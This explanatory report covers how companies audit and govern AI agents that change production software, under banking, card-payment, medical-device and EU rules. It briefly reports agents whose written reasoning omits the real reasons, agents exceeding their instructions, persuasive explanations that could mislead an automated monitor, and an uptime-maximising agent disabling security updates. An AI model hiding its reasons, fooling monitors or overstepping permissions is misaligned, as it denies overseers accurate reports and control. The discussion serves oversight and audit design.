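Google requires its agents to log their chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works towards an answer. The log covers the signals used, the explanations considered, the reasons for the choice and the agent's confidence. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say this log and a stored trace of the agent's actions make every autonomous decision "fully auditable".

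The weak point is that the text may not give the real reasons. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, describes a direct test in which researchers gave models multiple-choice questions that included a hint about the answer. When the hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. That model is now old, but newer ones aren't necessarily easier to follow. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor.

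A record of an agent's actions doesn't depend on the agent's honesty or self-knowledge if other software writes the record and the agent can't edit it. If the shop's agent restarts the payment service at 3 a.m. and leaves an explanation, such a record will show the restart even if the explanation is wrong.

| What the agent wrote | What the record of actions can settle |
|---|---|
| "The database was healthy" | Whether it queried the database, and what came back |
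| "Memory use was normal" | Whether it got a reading or an "access denied" error |
| "I ruled out the afternoon's release" | Whether it ever opened the release log |
| "I restarted the service because this was the safest option" | When it restarted which copies, with whose permission, but not why |

Anthropic relies on the same distinction in its automated check for Claude Code. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve a bad command. Including the explanations and the results of earlier commands made the check worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions. Withholding the user's messages too made it block actions that users had plainly requested. A useful record therefore has to include what the person asked for.

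Records of actions have limits too. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, Anthropic's check missed 17%. In those misses, it usually identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A list of commands also doesn't show which explanations the agent never considered, and an engineer with only the list may need hours to work out what the agent was trying to do. The agent's written reasons are a good guide to where to look. The Kiro team's triage agent makes those reasons easier to check by linking each claim to the query behind it.

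That link proves that the agent ran the query, but not that the result influenced its decision. An engineer can test for that influence by replaying the incident on a copy with one piece of evidence removed. Suppose the agent says it chose a rollback because of the release log. If it recommends the rollback in nine out of ten replays with the log and eight out of ten without it, the log probably wasn't the main reason.

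## Who is answerable for an agent's change under existing rules?

The company that runs the software is answerable for an agent's changes to it. Buying the agent from a vendor doesn't transfer that responsibility, although a contract may let the company recover some of its losses. Financial firms may let an agent write, test and install a change, but they must keep approval independent of whoever made the change. It is unsettled whether a second agent can provide that independence.

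### What separation of duties protects against

Suppose a programmer at a bank adds code that rounds every interest payment down to the nearest cent and sends the remainder to his own account. The tests pass because they check only whole cents. If he can also approve and install the change, nobody else has to look at it. Requiring a colleague's approval would stop the theft unless the colleague was careless or dishonest.

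The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), the security rules for companies that handle card payments, separates roles because a second person may catch a mistake and two people would have to collude to hide a fraud. Regulated firms also test and record each change so that an auditor can work out a year later what changed, who agreed to it and on what evidence.

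### Can one agent approve another's change?

One agent can arguably review another's changes. A company can give the two agents different instructions, credentials and evidence, and the reviewing agent has nothing to gain from a theft. The payment card standard allows automated code review, and requires a reviewer other than the author only when the review is manual. It also lets one person in a small team hold several roles if extra procedures keep that person accountable.

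Security agencies from five countries accept approval by AI agents within limits. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends splitting agents into roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". It also recommends that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person approve high-stakes actions as well.

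The first objection is that agents can share errors. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that a workflow of agents can merge separate roles into one process, especially if the agents share a model.

Fraud is a different problem, because somebody configures the agents. Suppose one employee in 100 would steal if given the chance. If a theft needs two independently chosen employees, the chance that both are dishonest is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If a single administrator can edit the instructions of both the writing agent and the approving agent, the chance rises to one in 100 again. NHIMG, an industry journal on machine identities, calls the control "only cosmetic" if an agent can change the policy, imitate the approver or reuse the same secret, and adds that no universal standard exists yet.

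The PCI Security Standards Council, the card industry's standard setter, objects on other grounds. Its *AI Principles* state that an AI system should not give management-level approval because it cannot accept responsibility. They also state that AI systems should not control the whole chain from writing software to deploying it without a person involved. The principles are guidance, but the Council also writes the binding standard.

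On the most defensible reading, one agent can make a change and another can check it, but these duties are separate only if different people control the agents. A named person must still accept responsibility for the change and use some judgment in approving it. Uniqus' *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function*, a consultancy's analysis, argues that if the approval is only a quick check, the agent has in effect made the decision, and people often approve almost everything.

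### Banks and listed companies

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and payment companies since January 2025. Article 17 of a technical standard, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law website, sets its detailed rules on changes. For every change to software, hardware or security settings, a firm must check the security requirements, test the change, document its purpose and expected outcome, and have a way to abort or reverse it. The firm must also ensure "the independence of the functions that approve changes" from those that request and implement them.

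The article refers to functions rather than people, so a bank could argue that an approving agent run by its risk department is independent of a coding agent run by its engineers. However, its supervisor might reject that argument.

Article 17 also requires a firm to have procedures with adequate safeguards for emergency changes, and to document, reassess and approve those changes after making them. An agent can therefore sometimes make a change before anybody has approved it.

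In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the management of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and outside auditors test those controls at larger companies. Suppose an auditor confirms in March that a program calculates interest correctly. The auditor can rely on that result in October only if the company's controls would have stopped anyone from altering the program unnoticed. If an agent has changed the program every night outside those controls, the March test is weak evidence that it still works correctly in October. This matters much more for an agent that can change the payment ledger than for one that can change only the marketing pages.

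Newer guidance leaves gaps. COSO, whose internal control framework most US companies use, published guidance on generative AI in February 2026. EY reads it as requiring evidence of how AI shaped a judgment as well as checks on the final output. In April 2026, US banking regulators revised their guidance on managing model risk but left out generative and agentic AI because it is new and changing quickly, according to quintona's *Agent Risk Management*. Banks' ordinary duties to control changes still apply.

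### Medical devices

Many medical devices, including some software, need clearance or approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and a significant change can require a new submission. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get certain changes authorised in advance. Jha's *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* lists the plan's three parts as a description of the changes, a protocol for making them and an assessment of their impact.

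For example, a program that looks for strokes on brain scans might have a plan that allows retraining on images from new scanners, as long as accuracy on a fixed set of test images doesn't fall. The manufacturer could then release each retrained version without another submission.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers devices with AI functions. MedPath's *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that manufacturers can also submit these plans for other types of device, and the FDA issued a draft guidance for all devices in August 2024.

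Even so, a plan suits an operations agent only when the manufacturer can describe the change beforehand, so it doesn't cover a repair the agent invents for an unforeseen fault. Many security patches don't need a new submission, and therefore don't need a plan, but the manufacturer still has to test them under its quality system. An agent that maintains a hospital's appointment website isn't changing a medical device.

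### Why industrial patches wait

In a factory or power station, software controls pumps, valves and motors. Installing a patch may mean restarting a controller, and a furnace or chemical reactor can't always stop for five minutes without damage. Operators often wait for the equipment's maker to test the patch, and may have to recheck the safety functions after installing it. They therefore save patches for planned maintenance and meanwhile protect the equipment in other ways, such as by isolating it from other networks.

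North American rules for the power grid allow for this delay. Under the CIP-007 standard, operators of covered systems must assess new security patches at least every 35 days. Within another 35 days, they must install the applicable ones or adopt a dated plan for reducing the risk. A patch can therefore wait 70 days before the operator has to do either, so an agent that writes the patch in an hour barely changes the timetable. Agents may be more useful for matching patches to equipment and drafting the plans.

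An agent with the wrong goal could make the delay permanent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots.

### The EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, such as cloud services and data centres. A recital in the Act as adopted in 2024 describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or people's health and safety. It gives fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example and excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

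An agent that restarts payment programs therefore probably isn't high-risk, while one that controls a data centre's fire alarms probably is. An agent whose mistake at a cloud company could cut off a hospital is harder to classify. The Act's definition also covers components whose failure endangers people or property, but it isn't clear how indirect that danger can be.

The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The Act doesn't generally require them to approve every action the system takes.

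A substantial modification is a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Patching a bank's ordinary payment program doesn't count, because the program isn't an AI system. But the bank may also use AI to assess borrowers' creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use. If an operations agent retunes that system in a way the assessment didn't foresee, the bank could take on the legal duties of the system's provider, including a new assessment.

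High-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for most of these uses. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) describes the law that postponed them.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU. They must fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Where feasible, they must keep those updates separate from new features, so an agent shouldn't bundle a security fix with an unrelated improvement. Most of these duties start on 11 December 2027.

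Reporting duties started on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It is less clear whether the manufacturer learns of an attack when its agent records it or when an employee reads the record.

The Act doesn't seem to cover a payment service that a bank builds for its own use, because the bank doesn't sell it as a product. The Act may cover the bank's mobile app and the server software that the app needs to work.

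### An agent patches a bank's payment service at 3 a.m.

A hypothetical EU bank runs a payment service that handles card data on a cloud host's machines. At 3 a.m., a new release starts rejecting some payments. An agent bought from a vendor writes a two-line patch, a second agent reviews it, and the first is ready to install it.

Under Article 17, the bank can approve an emergency change afterwards. The card rules are stricter. They require documented approval from authorised people for every production change, according to The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.5.1*. The PCI Security Standards Council accepts that a responsible person might authorise AI patching in advance, with anything from a blanket approval to one for each system, depending on the risk. But a blanket approval probably doesn't cover code an agent has just written, because agents would then write, review and deploy it without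 anyone looking at it.

The Council lets AI act before approval when the action makes a system more secure, such as isolating it during an attack. A patch that restores payments doesn't qualify, because it keeps the system open.

A rollback is easier to defend than a patch, because people have already approved the earlier version and Article 17 requires the bank to have fall-back procedures ready. The agent could therefore roll back at 3 a.m. under a procedure approved in advance and leave the patch for an engineer. If the earlier version can't read the stored data, the agent should wake somebody.

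The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are stricter. They recommend agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which excludes repairing a bank's payment service. Their advice isn't binding, but a supervisor could reasonably ask why the bank ignored it.

If the bank does let the agent act, it needs the following.

| Stage | What the bank needs | Source of the duty or advice |
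|---|---|---|
| Before | An emergency procedure that lists what the agent may change and who authorised it | Article 17, card standard |
| Before | A working fall-back procedure | Article 17 |
| Before | A separate identity and narrow, temporary credentials for each agent | Security agencies |
| Before | A named person responsible for the agent's actions | Card industry's AI principles |
| During | Test results, a code review and a record of the security impact | Card standard, EU technical standard |
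| During | Logs that the agent cannot edit, and a way to stop it | Security agencies |
| Afterwards | A person's decision to keep, replace or reverse the change | Article 17 |
| Afterwards | A report to the supervisor if the incident was major | EU rules on incident reports |

Testing the patch may be harder than writing it. Under Article 16 of the technical standard, test environments normally hold only anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised production data. Real data needs approval and can stay there only briefly. Without real data, the agent may be unable to reproduce the fault.

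The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2024) requires a bank to send the first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If the bank classifies this one at 5 a.m., it has until 9 a.m., so somebody has to understand what the agent did before most of the staff arrive.

### Bank, agent vendor and cloud host

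Supervisors and customers will turn to the bank first. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, a bank's management body is ultimately responsible for technology risk, and the bank remains fully responsible when it uses outside suppliers. EU payment law also generally makes a bank liable to customers for payments it executes wrongly, whether an engineer or an agent caused the error.

The bank can then try to recover its losses, but it needs to establish whose failure caused them.

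| What went wrong | Who would probably be at fault | Evidence the bank would need |
|---|---|---|
| The bank gave the agent administrator rights | The bank | The permissions in force that night |
| The agent ignored limits that the vendor had promised to enforce | The vendor | The promised limits and a log of the agent's actions |
| The vendor changed the model without the notice it had promised | The vendor | The model version before and after |
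| The host's access controls let through a forbidden action | The cloud host | The rule and the host's own log |

Suppliers will often blame the permissions the bank granted, much as Amazon attributed the Kiro incident to user error. The evidence may also be scattered among all three companies. PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* describes a failure in the layer that coordinated several business systems. No alert went off, and people found the failure only through manual analysis.

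The Act requires a bank's contracts with technology suppliers to cover matters such as help during incidents. For critical functions, the contracts must also give the bank and its supervisors rights to inspect and audit the supplier. The Act doesn't determine who pays for an agent's mistake, and standard contracts usually limit what a supplier owes. AWS's standard customer agreement, for example, has capped its liability at what the customer paid for the service in the previous twelve months. If the bank paid €60,000 a year for the agent under a similar cap and a bad patch cost it €2 million, it would bear €1.94 million of the loss even if the vendor had clearly broken the contract. A large bank may be able to negotiate a higher cap.

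New EU product-liability rules won't help the bank much. They treat software as a product and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But they compensate individuals for harm such as injury, damaged property and lost personal data, and don't cover a company's lost income.

KPMG warns that a vendor's SOC 1 report, an auditor's report on the controls that matter for customers' financial reporting, may not address the risks of agents. These reports can also depend on controls that the customer's staff must carry out. If the report depends on a bank employee reviewing each patch, and nobody does, the bank can't rely on it.

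The PCI Security Standards Council wants one person inside the bank to hold ultimate responsibility. That person needs the authority to narrow the agent's permissions, refuse a model update and switch the agent off. Without that authority, they would take the blame for decisions that the vendor and other departments made.
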